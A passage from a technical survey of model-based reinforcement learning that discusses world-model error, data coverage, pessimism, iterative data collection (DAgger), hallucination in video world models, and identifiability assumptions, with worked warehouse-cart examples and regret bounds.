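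The guarantee requires the model class to contain the true dynamics. If every model in the class represents the ramp as level floor, no model in the plausible set predicts a stall, so taking the lowest return over the set gives no protection. A threshold that is too tight can cause the same failure by excluding the true dynamics from the plausible set.

Searching over all policies and all plausible models together is also hard, so Uehara and Sun develop another method that samples models according to their probability given the data and improves the policy a little in each. This method needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior distribution of environments.

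### Small changes to the current policy

Delgrange and colleagues avoid uncertainty estimates by limiting how much each update can change the policy. They divide the new probability of each action by the old one, and require every ratio to lie between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. The old and new policies must also allow the same actions. Let $D$ be the largest ratio. If $C$ is below $1/\gamma$, the difference between the new policy's real return and its return in the world model is at most

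$$\bar T\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma} .$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average episode length under the old policy, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's reward and transition losses, averaged over that policy's visits. The constant $K_V$ limits how sharply the modelled value can change with the distance between internal states. The result assumes that episodes end, that $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2, and that the modelled dynamics stretch distances by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step under the new policy.

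The limit on $D$ is $1/\gamma$ because a ratio of $D$ per step can compound to $D^t$ after $t$ steps, while discounting multiplies the weight of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The sum over all steps is finite only if $\gamma D<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, no action's probability can rise by more than about 1% per update. The factor $1/(1/D-\gamma)$ is 100 for an unchanged policy, 199 for a ratio of 1.005, and about 10,100 for a ratio of 1.01.

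An engineer can calculate the ratios and estimate the losses from fresh runs of the current policy, which is easier than estimating the model's error in places without data. However, the policy can change only slowly. If the current policy turns onto the ramp in one episode in 1,000, it needs more than 600 updates at $\gamma=0.99$, with new data after each, before it can make the turn in half of its episodes. A policy that never makes the turn can't learn to make it. The guarantee for each update compares the new policy with the previous one, so it doesn't bound the regret against the best policy.

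Small updates also help when the model compresses states. A model may merge two states that have the same value under the current policy, but they may need different actions once the policy changes. In a small maze built to cause this problem, the standard algorithm PPO merged two such cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while Deep SPI kept them separate and reached about 8.

The practical version of Deep SPI removes the incentive to exceed the ratio limits but doesn't strictly enforce them. Across 57 Atari games, it performed better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that added the same model losses without this restriction. In these tests, the policy learned from real experience, and the world model only shaped its internal representation. Delgrange and colleagues also trained a variant on runs simulated by the world model. It learned useful behaviour in several games, but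 its median score was below those of both baselines, so the Atari results give little support for optimising a policy inside the model.

### Recent uses of pessimism

The ideas from 2020 are still in use. The 2026 overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents MOPO's penalties and MOReL's restrictions as the typical responses to model error in offline learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data. The penalty still depends on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, so the policy can still exploit the model's errors where that estimate is too low.

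*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs when they enter an unreliable region. This is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model whose final state gives a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. Stopping with zero is a cautious estimate only if continuing would have earned at least zero. If a cart loses a point for every step until it delivers, a planner could raise its predicted return by driving the cart onto the unknown ramp to end the run. The paper uses a limit on the range of possible values to account for the effect of stopping.

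Other recent planners have no explicit pessimism. In *World Action Planner*, a vision-language model corrects obvious failures in the imagined outcomes, such as collisions, and ranks the remaining candidates, but the search applies no penalty for model uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues describe their split of the planning loss as a single-step error decomposition and do not claim it guarantees performance.

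## Collecting data from the policies to be used

If a log has no data from the ramp, an engineer who still has access to the warehouse can send a cart there to find out whether it stalls. More generally, running the planner's chosen policy collects data from the places where that policy relies on the model. But refitting the model on these data usually changes the policy, and the new policy visits other places, so a guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of models and policies.

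### Alternating between planning and data collection

Control engineers often work this way in practice. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their algorithm extends DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for learning to imitate an expert. Besides a class of models and a planner, it requires an *exploration distribution* $\nu$ over state-action pairs, which might come from expert demonstrations or an existing controller. Round $i$ starts with a model $\hat P_i$ and has four steps:

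1. The planner finds the best policy $\pi_i$ in the model.
2. The engineer collects a batch of real transitions, half of them from $\nu$ and half from runs of $\pi_i$. Each run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, and only its last transition goes into the batch.
3. The batch joins all the earlier data.
4. The learner fits the next model, $\hat P_{i+1}$, to everything collected so far.

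Because of the random stopping, the transitions from $\pi_i$ follow its discounted occupancy distribution. At $\gamma=0.99$, a run lasts 100 steps on average but contributes only one transition. After $N$ rounds, the engineer can use the policy with the highest real return or a mixture that picks one of the $N$ policies at random before each run.

Suppose $\nu$ is the logged distribution, the first model treats the ramp as level floor, and the first plan crosses the ramp. The ramp makes up 10% of the new policy's steps, so a batch of 100 transitions contains about five ramp transitions. The chance that it contains none is about 0.6%. A log of 100 transitions would have only about a 1% chance of containing any.

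The exploration half of the batch addresses the opposite mistake, in which the model wrongly predicts a stall on the ramp and the planner avoids it. The planner's own runs then never provide the data needed to correct the model, so that data must come from $\nu$. If $\nu$ were the logged distribution, only one transition in 20,000 would come from the ramp, so demonstrations that cross it would be a much better choice.

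### How the learned policy's coverage coefficient disappears

Ross and Bagnell first analyse an engineer who collects data from $\nu$ once, fits a model $\hat P$ and plans. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a planner that finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ in the model, the regret against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$\frac{C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi^*}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\big],$$

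where $C_{\hat\pi}$ and $C_{\pi^*}$ are the two policies' coverage coefficients relative to $\nu$. They construct examples in which this bound holds with equality. The engineer can choose $\nu$ to keep $C_{\pi^*}$ small, but learns $C_{\hat\pi}$ only after planning.

With repeated collection, half of each batch comes from the learned policy. Let $e_i(q)$ be the average $L_1$ error of model $\hat P_i$ under a distribution $q$. The simulation lemma and the planning regret bound give

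$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_i)\le\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\big[e_i(d^{\pi_i})+e_i(d^{\pi^*})\big],$$

with discounted occupancies throughout. The second error is at most $C_{\pi^*}e_i(\nu)$. Since $C_{\pi^*}$ is at least 1, the sum in brackets is at most $C_{\pi^*}[e_i(d^{\pi_i})+e_i(\nu)]$. Each of these two distributions supplies half the batch, so this equals $2C_{\pi^*}$ times the model's error on the batch distribution $\rho_i$. Hence

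$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_i)\le\frac{\gamma\,C_{\pi^*}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;e_i(\rho_i).$$

The coefficient $C_{\hat\pi}$ no longer appears because the batch includes data from the learned policy. However, the learner fitted $\hat P_i$ before the engineer collected batch $i$, and the planner may have chosen $\pi_i$ because the model was wrong about it. The argument so far does not bound $e_i(\rho_i)$.

Online learning supplies the missing limit. In each round, an online learner commits to a model and then receives the data used to score it. Its *online regret* $r_N$, measured in prediction loss rather than return, is its average loss over $N$ rounds minus the average loss of the single model that would have done best over all of them. A *no-regret* method makes $r_N$ shrink to zero, typically like $1/\sqrt N$, even if an adversary chooses each batch after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also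 holds when a planner exploits the model's mistakes. For convex losses, refitting on all the data so far with a suitable penalty on complicated models is a no-regret method.

If the online loss is the $L_1$ error, averaging the last inequality over the rounds gives

$$J(\pi^*)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J(\pi_i)\le\frac{\gamma\,C_{\pi^*}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\min_{P'\in\mathcal P}e_{P'}(\bar\rho)+r_N\Big],$$

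where $\bar\rho$ is the average of the batch distributions and $e_{P'}(\bar\rho)$ is the error of model $P'$ on it. The left-hand side is the regret of the mixture policy, and the best policy in the sequence does at least as well. Observed transitions don't reveal the $L_1$ error directly, so the learner usually minimises a loss that limits it, such as the negative log-likelihood or, for deterministic dynamics, the share of wrong predictions.

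The guarantee limits the average over rounds, so individual rounds can still go badly. Suppose the first model wrongly predicts that each of 100 untested shortcuts saves time, and each trial corrects only one prediction. The first 100 plans can then all fail. After 10,000 rounds, those failures make up 1% of all rounds.

### What the guarantee still requires

At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900. If $C_{\pi^*}=1$, keeping the regret below 10 out of 100 requires an average $L_1$ error of about 0.001, or one wrong prediction in roughly 2,000 transitions. A single round of collection with $C_{\hat\pi}=1{,}000$ would require about one wrong prediction in a million transitions. But if the comparison policy has a coefficient of 1,000, repeated collection still requires about one in 2 million. If $\nu$ were an equal mixture of logged data and runs over the ramp, the ramp policy's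 coefficient would be only 2.

Some model in the class must also fit the aggregated data. Ross and Bagnell call their guarantee agnostic because the class need not contain the true dynamics, but the bound grows with the error of the best model in the class. If every model in the class treats the ramp as level floor and the plans keep crossing it, about 5% of predictions on the aggregated data stay wrong, compared with 0.01% on the log alone. The algorithm therefore either finds good policies or produces a dataset that no model in the class can fit, which is a sign that the engineer needs a better class. This diagnosis is harder when the dynamics are random, because even the true model then has a positive log-likelihood loss.

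The equal split matters for the same reason. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert demonstrations only in the first round. As other data accumulate, a model from a class that can't fit all the data may become less accurate on the demonstrations. If exploration data made up only 1% of each batch, the argument above would give a bound 50 times as large for $C_{\pi^*}=1$.

The guarantee doesn't automatically cover the last policy, which is the one an engineer would usually keep. Ross and Bagnell prove separately that if the policies' occupancy distributions eventually stay within an $L_1$ distance $\epsilon$ of some fixed distribution, the last policy's return is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the mixture's in the limit. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is 1 out of a possible 100. The algorithm doesn't ensure that the distributions meet this condition.

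### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The tasks were hovering under random disturbances and the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing inwards. They compared DAgger with Batch, which collected the same number of transitions but took all of them from $\nu$. They ran each method with three versions of $\nu$: random deviations from the desired trajectory, runs of an expert controller, and runs of that controller with extra noise in its commands. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

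For hovering, the methods fitted linear models to 100 new transitions per round. In one version, the controls took effect one step late, a delay that the models could not represent from the current state. DAgger reached good performance with all three exploration distributions, with and without the delay. Batch did so with only one of the three in each version. DAgger also eventually outperformed the expert. The expert relied on a linear approximation that was accurate near hover, but disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from hover. DAgger fitted its model to the states that the helicopter reached.

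The funnel experiment used 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds, with a separate linear correction for each time step. The initial model could not produce the manoeuvre. DAgger again succeeded with every exploration distribution and outperformed Batch. Abbeel and Ng's method improved on the initial policy in both tasks but then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this levelling off to the lack of expert data after the first round.

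These results support the theory in the case where it matters most, when no model in the class is right everywhere. But the models were small, the planner could find a good controller quickly, and crashes had no consequences.

### Coverage and hallucination in a large video model

Large video models rarely meet the conditions of such theorems, but they have a similar problem. Their predictions can look realistic while departing from the true dynamics, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that this is mainly a data coverage problem, and that the model's own signals can guide the collection of better data.

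MMBench2 is a dataset of 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated control tasks. It includes expert, random and deliberately perturbed behaviour, as well as human play. A 350-million-parameter model was trained on 200 of the tasks, with the other ten held out. The model's tokenizer compresses each image into a list of numbers and reconstructs images from such lists. Another part predicts the next list from past lists and actions.

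Hansen and Wang distinguish failures at three stages. The tokenizer may reconstruct the wrong scene, for example a maze with the walls of a different maze. The dynamics model may ignore the action. Over several steps, a predicted scene may also become physically impossible, such as when a ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. They propose three signals, which require no labels and no extra training:

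- The *round-trip residual* measures how much a predicted list changes when the tokenizer turns it into an image and back.
- *Flow instability* measures how much the prediction shifts between the successive refinement steps that produce it.
- *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with rollout quality. They measure quality as the improvement in PSNR, a logarithmic measure of image accuracy, over repeating the last real frame.

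The first remedy was to sample the existing training data evenly across tasks instead of frames. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the total, and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. Balanced sampling improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average. It also made predictions more sensitive to actions, raising the ratio of error with shuffled actions to error with correct actions by 0.29. Giving the dynamics model the same extra training with ordinary sampling raised the ratio by only 0.02, so longer training explains little of the increase. Balanced sampling did not improve rollouts on the ten unseen tasks, which had no training data to rebalance.

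For those tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories per task from each of several sources. They also collected new data for ten familiar tasks and fine-tuned the model on data from both groups of tasks together. In the curiosity-driven version, a planner simulated candidate action sequences and carried out the one with the highest round-trip residual, which directed data collection towards places where the model was likely to fail. They then planned with each fine-tuned model and scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

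| New data | Rollout quality, unseen tasks (dB) | Planning score, unseen tasks | Planning score, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions without a model | – | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| No action taken | +0.66 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
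| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Curiosity reached 90% of the expert score on unseen tasks without using an expert. However, its improvement over the model without new data was only 57% of the improvement from expert data. The combined dataset scored highest on unseen tasks, but it was also larger because it pooled all the other sources. On familiar tasks, it scored lower than four of the five sources used alone. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

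Adding data from random actions improved predictions on unseen tasks by about 15 decibels but made planning worse than adding no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that planning depends on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that lead to the goal, and random actions seldom reach those situations. The planner also starts its search from the suggestions of a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, so expert data could have improved those suggestions as well as the model.

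### How far the coverage explanation goes

The fine-tuning results are the best evidence for the coverage explanation because they come from changing the data. The benefit also depended on which policy generated the test data. On expert trajectories, rollout quality was higher after training on expert data than on human play (2.64 against 2.20 decibels). On human trajectories, it was higher after training on human play (5.58 against 3.04 decibels). We would expect this pattern from a bound that averages error over the target policy's occupancy.

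The signals themselves are weaker evidence. Hansen and Wang tested how well different measures separated tasks with a given failure from tasks without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For diverging scenes, their three signals scored between 0.919 and 0.939. Distance from the nearest training examples, a more direct measure of coverage, scored 0.731, and the number of training frames scored 0.534. Scene motion alone scored 0.927, higher than the round-trip residual. For ignored actions, distance from the training examples scored 0.814, still below all three signals. Both coverage measures are crude, so these results don't refute the explanation. But a signal can predict errors because a scene is hard to model, even where there is plenty of data.

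Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they tested one model size on simulated tasks, and that larger models or real robots with noisy, incomplete observations may behave differently. They also kept the dynamics architecture fixed, so their experiments show that better data help, but not that coverage matters more than architecture or size. Their comparison of tokenizers shows that suitable coverage can come from other environments, at least for perception. On the unseen tasks, a publicly available tokenizer trained on far more data reconstructed images with a PSNR of 36.62 decibels, compared with 17.34 for their own tokenizer before fine-tuning.

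### Choosing whose behaviour to record

The most reliable policy for collecting data isn't necessarily the most informative. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found that robot policies often became more reliable late in training but lost some of the rarer behaviours that succeed from difficult starting positions. To test how this affects world models, they trained two on the same demonstrations of a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, plus 200 runs from an earlier saved version of the policy for one model and 200 from the final version for the other. The training data included failed runs.

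On 100 new runs from other versions of the policy, the model trained on the earlier version's runs was 1.1 decibels more accurate, or about 22% lower in squared pixel error. The difference stayed the same when the model continued from its own predictions. However, the earlier policy also succeeded 10 percentage points more often, so breadth was not the only difference between the two datasets. In two simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs from each version and similar average success rates, the earlier version's data again gave lower errors, but the reported gaps at the second prediction step were only 2.5% and 1.2%.

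Mixing agents is another way to broaden the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what happens in text-based environments. For a set of simulated science tasks, they compared training on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with training on 1,000 from each of four agents, including GPT-4o. To test the world models, they let agents act inside them, replayed the chosen actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replays by each agent's success rate when acting directly in the real environment.

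This ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent that supplied no training data. But it fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.87 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the mixed data included Claude's own trajectories. Across the four agents that supplied no data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the actual success rate of the replayed actions rose only from 33.3% to 33.7%. This average gives a lot of weight to GPT-4o-mini, which rarely succeeded.

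Mixed data did make the simulated success rates of these four agents more accurate, reducing their average distance from the real rates from 11.3 to 6.3 percentage points. The model trained on one agent's data underestimated all four rates, while the model trained on data from several agents overestimated them. With a fixed number of trajectories, broader data therefore improved results for some uses and some agents but worsened them for others.

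*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) had earlier used the model's estimated error to choose which environments to collect data from. Its method, WAKER, prepares a model for tasks not yet specified. The theory replaces the unknown future policies with an exploration policy that seeks out the largest model error. If $\varepsilon$ is that policy's average total variation error inside the model, the regret for any later reward between 0 and 1 is at most $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing regret of at most 10 requires $\varepsilon$ to be no more than about 0.00025. The result assumes that the model's internal state captures everything relevant and that the planner finds the best policy in the model.

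In practice, WAKER estimates error from the disagreement within an ensemble. It picks a random environment 20% of the time and otherwise favours environments with high estimated error. Rigter and colleagues measured average performance in the worst 10 of 100 test environments. In a block-sorting task, WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 for choosing environments uniformly and 0.24 for always using the most complex one. When the robot explored with random actions, WAKER scored only 0.007, so choosing the right environment helped little without a good exploration policy. WAKER also underestimates error where the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction, so it does not favour collecting data there.

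### Dangerous states and moving distributions

Collecting data from a new policy means letting it make mistakes in the real environment. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes robots that collect data on missed grasps, early releases and failed insertions to train a world model for evaluating policies. Such failures are acceptable when the robot can try again. Ross and Bagnell stopped training runs for hovering when the simulated helicopter strayed too far, but stopping at that point may be too late with a real aircraft.

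Rare accidents are especially hard to learn about, because collecting enough examples takes many trials and causes damage. Suppose a cart has a 1% chance of toppling each time it crosses the ramp. Estimating this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 crossings, and the cart will topple in about 100 of them. Stopping the cart before each accident avoids the damage, but then the training data contain no examples of the outcome that is most important to predict.

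Li and colleagues tested a partial remedy in a simulated web shop, where buying an item ends the episode. Before each purchase, the agent used the world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if it predicted failure. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two such checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. They attribute the decline to the checks changing the agent's behaviour, which moves it away from the model's training data. The world model could judge purchases only because it had been trained on good and bad purchases by other agents.

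Each update of the policy also makes the latest data less representative. *Rollback* (2026) gives the example of a robot model trained on human demonstrations that predicts a block will stay upright when it should topple. A search for better behaviour can exploit this error and record a failure as a success, so the method keeps retraining the world model as the policy improves. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which each round updates the world model on new successes and failures together with older data. The updated model then generates new imagined runs for the next policy.

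In Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, model $\hat P_i$ and policy $\pi_i$ are both fixed before batch $i$ is collected, so the part of the batch that comes from $\pi_i$ can be used to certify the model's error under that policy. If one of 50 rounds is chosen after all the batches have been seen, certifying an error below 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 8,500 independent transitions from $\pi_i$, all predicted correctly, compared with 4,600 for a single model and policy chosen in advance. Refitting the model on the test batch and planning again may give a better policy, but that policy has to be tested on new data.

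## Assumptions that let a model predict outside its data

An engineer who can't send a cart up the ramp may still predict what will happen there, because gravity works the same way on a slope as it does elsewhere. This prediction requires an assumption that connects the places with data to the places without it. When the assumption holds, a model can be accurate even under a policy whose coverage coefficient is infinite.

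### A straight line and a parabola

Suppose the true relationship is $y=x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The best-fitting straight line is $x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or a typical error of about 0.07. At $x=3$ this line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. More data from the same interval only bring the fitted line closer to $x-\tfrac16$, so the error at $x=3$ stays near 6.17.

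By contrast, a quadratic fitted to the same range without noise predicts the value at $x=3$ exactly, because any three distinct points determine the curve. If each recorded value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the prediction at $x=3$ is about $8.3/\sqrt n$, or 0.83 with 100 points and 0.083 with 10,000. The model can predict at $x=3$ without data nearby because the quadratic class contains the true curve and the data determine which member of the class it is.

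A model class that is larger than necessary makes prediction outside the data harder. Adding a cubic term keeps the true curve in the class, but with 10,000 points it raises the standard error at $x=3$ from 0.083 to 0.81. The error grows because cubic curves that almost coincide between $x=0$ and $x=1$ can be far apart at $x=3$.

For the cart, a similar formula might give the next speed as

$$v'=v+\theta_1u-\theta_2\sin\phi,$$

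where $u$ is the motor command and $\phi$ is the slope of the floor. If the formula is correct and the engineer knows $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, it predicts the speed on any slope.

### Maximum likelihood when the class is right

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general result of this kind. "Well-specified" means the same as realisable, and their classes have $d$ real-valued parameters. The theorem uses the *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their true values. Let $I_\rho$ be this matrix under the training distribution and $I_\pi$ the matrix under the target policy's occupancy distribution. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the maximum-likelihood model's excess loss under the target policy is at most

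$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_\pi I_\rho^{-1}\big)\ln(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The excess loss is the expected negative log-likelihood minus that of the true model. Half of it limits the average squared total variation distance, so the result can be used in the simulation lemma.

The trace comes from two approximations. With enough data, the errors in the estimated parameters have a covariance of about $I_\rho^{-1}/n$. Near the true parameters, the target loss grows with the square of these errors, weighted by $I_\pi$. The expected excess loss is therefore about half the trace of $I_\pi I_\rho^{-1}/n$.

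The proof needs the following conditions:

- The first and second derivatives of the training loss must be close to their expected values with high probability.
- The third derivatives of the loss must be bounded.
- The training loss must have a single local minimum.
- The matrix $I_\rho$ must be invertible, and $n$ must exceed a threshold that depends on the problem.

The density ratio doesn't have to be bounded. In one of the paper's examples, the training inputs to a linear regression are $d$ independent standard normals, and the target distribution shifts their mean by a vector $\alpha$. If the spread stays the same, the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2+d$. With $d=10$ and a shift of length 10, the trace rises from 10 to 110, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as much data. The second moment of the density ratio would be about $10^{43}$, which makes bounds based on the ratio useless.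 The sample-size threshold is about 1,000, ignoring constants and a logarithm.

Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound under similar conditions. With enough data, no method can improve on the trace divided by $n$ by more than a constant factor. Importance weighting is therefore unnecessary in this setting and generally makes the estimate less precise.

Learning about the ramp can still take a lot of data. Suppose one parameter affects predictions only on the ramp, and each ramp transition is equally informative about it. That parameter adds $0.1/0.0001=1{,}000$ to the trace, which equals the cart's coverage coefficient. If no logged cart crossed the ramp, $I_\rho$ isn't invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. Less ramp data can be enough when the parameters that affect predictions on the ramp also affect predictions in places the logged data covers well.

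If the class is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong model for the target, as the straight line did. Weighting the training points helps only if some of them lie in the target region. For a target between 0.9 and 1, the unweighted line has a typical error of 0.12, while a weighted line has an error of about 0.0007 once there are enough data. For a target at $x=3$, every training point has a weight of zero. Ge and colleagues' theorem on weighting therefore assumes a bounded density ratio, although it doesn't require the class to contain the true model.

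They argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified. This may be true, but many settings of a large neural network's weights can give the same predictions, which conflicts with the assumptions of a unique minimum and an invertible $I_\rho$. They leave covariate shift without these conditions to future work. However, one of their examples, *phase retrieval*, doesn't need unique parameters: a parameter vector and its negative give identical predictions, and a similar bound still holds.

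### When data identify the parameters

In control engineering, *system identification* means estimating a system's dynamics from recorded inputs and outputs. Engineers call sufficiently varied input *persistent excitation*. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) give the simplest case in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, where $y=\varphi\theta$, $\varphi$ is known and $\theta$ is unknown. One noise-free observation identifies $\theta$ if and only if $\varphi\neq0$.

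In the cart formula, once $\theta_1$ is known, the only unknown term is $-\theta_2\sin\phi$. On level floor $\sin\phi=0$, so level driving cannot identify $\theta_2$, however much data it produces. A single noise-free transition on any slope would identify it. Mejari and colleagues check their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, which defines 0/0 as 0. The estimate from level floor would therefore be $\theta_2=0$ whatever the true value, and a cart model with $\theta_2=0$ predicts the same motion on the ramp as on level floor.

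When a model has several parameters, the data can be uninformative even if each input varies a lot. Suppose the speed follows $v'=av+bu$ with $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, and the logging policy always brakes with $u=-2v$. Then every record satisfies $v'=0.8v$, and all the models below fit perfectly.

| Model | Prediction under the logging policy, $u=-2v$ | Prediction under a new policy, $u=-5v$ |
|---|---|---|
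| True dynamics: $a=1$, $b=0.1$ | $0.8v$ | $0.5v$ |
| Command has no effect: $a=0.8$, $b=0$ | $0.8v$ | $0.8v$ |
| Command has the opposite effect: $a=0.6$, $b=-0.1$ | $0.8v$ | $1.1v$ |

The last model predicts that harder braking speeds the cart up. *BLISS* (2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this ambiguity in a linear system with fully observed states. If each row of a matrix holds one recorded state and its input, noise-free data determine the dynamics uniquely if and only if the matrix's columns are linearly independent. Here the column of commands is $-2$ times the column of speeds, so the condition fails.

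Adding random variation to the commands fixes this, but the bound is looser when the variation is smaller. Suppose the speed has a standard deviation of 1 under both policies. If the added variation also has a standard deviation of 1, the trace in Ge and colleagues' bound is 10 for the new policy, compared with 2 for the logging policy. If the added variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the trace for the new policy is 901.

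An engineer can also check the input sequence before running it. A sequence is persistently exciting of order $K$ if its windows of $K$ consecutive inputs span all $K$ dimensions. A constant motor command has order 1 because all its windows are the same. A result by Willems, quoted in *BLISS*, guarantees linearly independent columns if the inputs can steer the system to any state and the sequence has order $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. For a cart described by position and speed, the required order is 3, which takes at least five inputs by the limit in *A note on input signal generators* (2026).

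*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) explains that if the recorded input excites the system enough, two models that respond identically to it are the same model and respond identically to every input. This conclusion is much stronger than a small average error on the recorded distribution, but it depends on the system being linear. Commands varied enough for a linear cart can still leave the ramp unexplored.

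### Error that grows with distance

Smoothness requires less knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose the true dynamics $f$ and the model $\hat f$ are deterministic, and their outputs change by at most $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ per unit of distance between inputs. For any new input $z$ and any training input $z_i$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\hat f(z)-f(z)\|\le\|\hat f(z_i)-f(z_i)\|+(L_f+L_{\hat f})\,\|z-z_i\| .$$

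The straight line has an error of 1/6 at $x=1$ and a slope of 1, while $x^2$ has a slope of at most 6 up to $x=3$. The error can therefore grow by at most 7 per unit of $x$, so at $x=3$ it is at most $\tfrac16+7\times2\approx14.2$. The true error there is 6.17. This bound holds even though the model class is misspecified, but more data between 0 and 1 can't remove the $7\times2$ term, which depends on the distance from the data.

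Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to whole tasks. Their theorem limits a policy's regret on an unseen task, not a world model's prediction error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's largest regret on any training task, and suppose every policy's return changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between tasks. The regret on a new task is then at most

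$$\varepsilon+2L\times(\text{distance to the nearest training task}).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the proof compares the two tasks twice, once for the best policy on the new task and once for the learned policy. The paper's suggested distance uses the largest difference in rewards and transition probabilities over all state-action pairs. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that carts are one percentage point more likely to slip at a single spot in one of them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the distance is 0.99, and the simulation lemma gives $L=100$. The distance term is then 198, although no return can exceed 100.

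The experiments support the general idea better than they support this bound. One of the four test environments was a simulated warehouse, where tasks differed in layout and number of robots. Training on several warehouse tasks raised performance on unseen ones to about 5.4 times that of single-task training, averaged over three methods. Adding more transitions from the same tasks improved training performance, but performance on unseen tasks levelled off. Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute the theoretical distance, so they measured coverage with hand-chosen descriptions of each task. Adding a training task can't lower this measure, so its rise along with performance is weak evidence for the theorem.

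Smoothness can fail when tasks differ abruptly. It can also fail within one warehouse, at the edge of the loading dock, where a small change in position can greatly change the outcome. Distance from the training data is a poor guide when there are many inputs, because covering the space takes too many training points. A grid with ten values for each of ten inputs has 10 billion points.

### Mechanisms with few inputs

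A cart's next speed may depend on its current speed and motor command but not on the colour of its load. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, the dynamics split into separate mechanisms:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i\big(s'_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the *parents* of $s'_i$, are the parts of the state and action that affect it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use this kind of factorisation to define causal models. With ten variables that each take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. If each variable has two parents, the ten mechanisms have only 1,000 combinations of parent values between them.

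If the model has the same structure, replacing one true mechanism at a time by its learned version shows that the total variation error of the whole prediction is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. Hence

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[\|\hat P-P\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\big]\le\sum_i C_i\,\mathbb E_\rho\big[\|\hat P_i-P_i\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\big],\qquad C_i=\max_{\mathrm{pa}_i}\frac{d^\pi(\mathrm{pa}_i)}{\rho(\mathrm{pa}_i)} .$$

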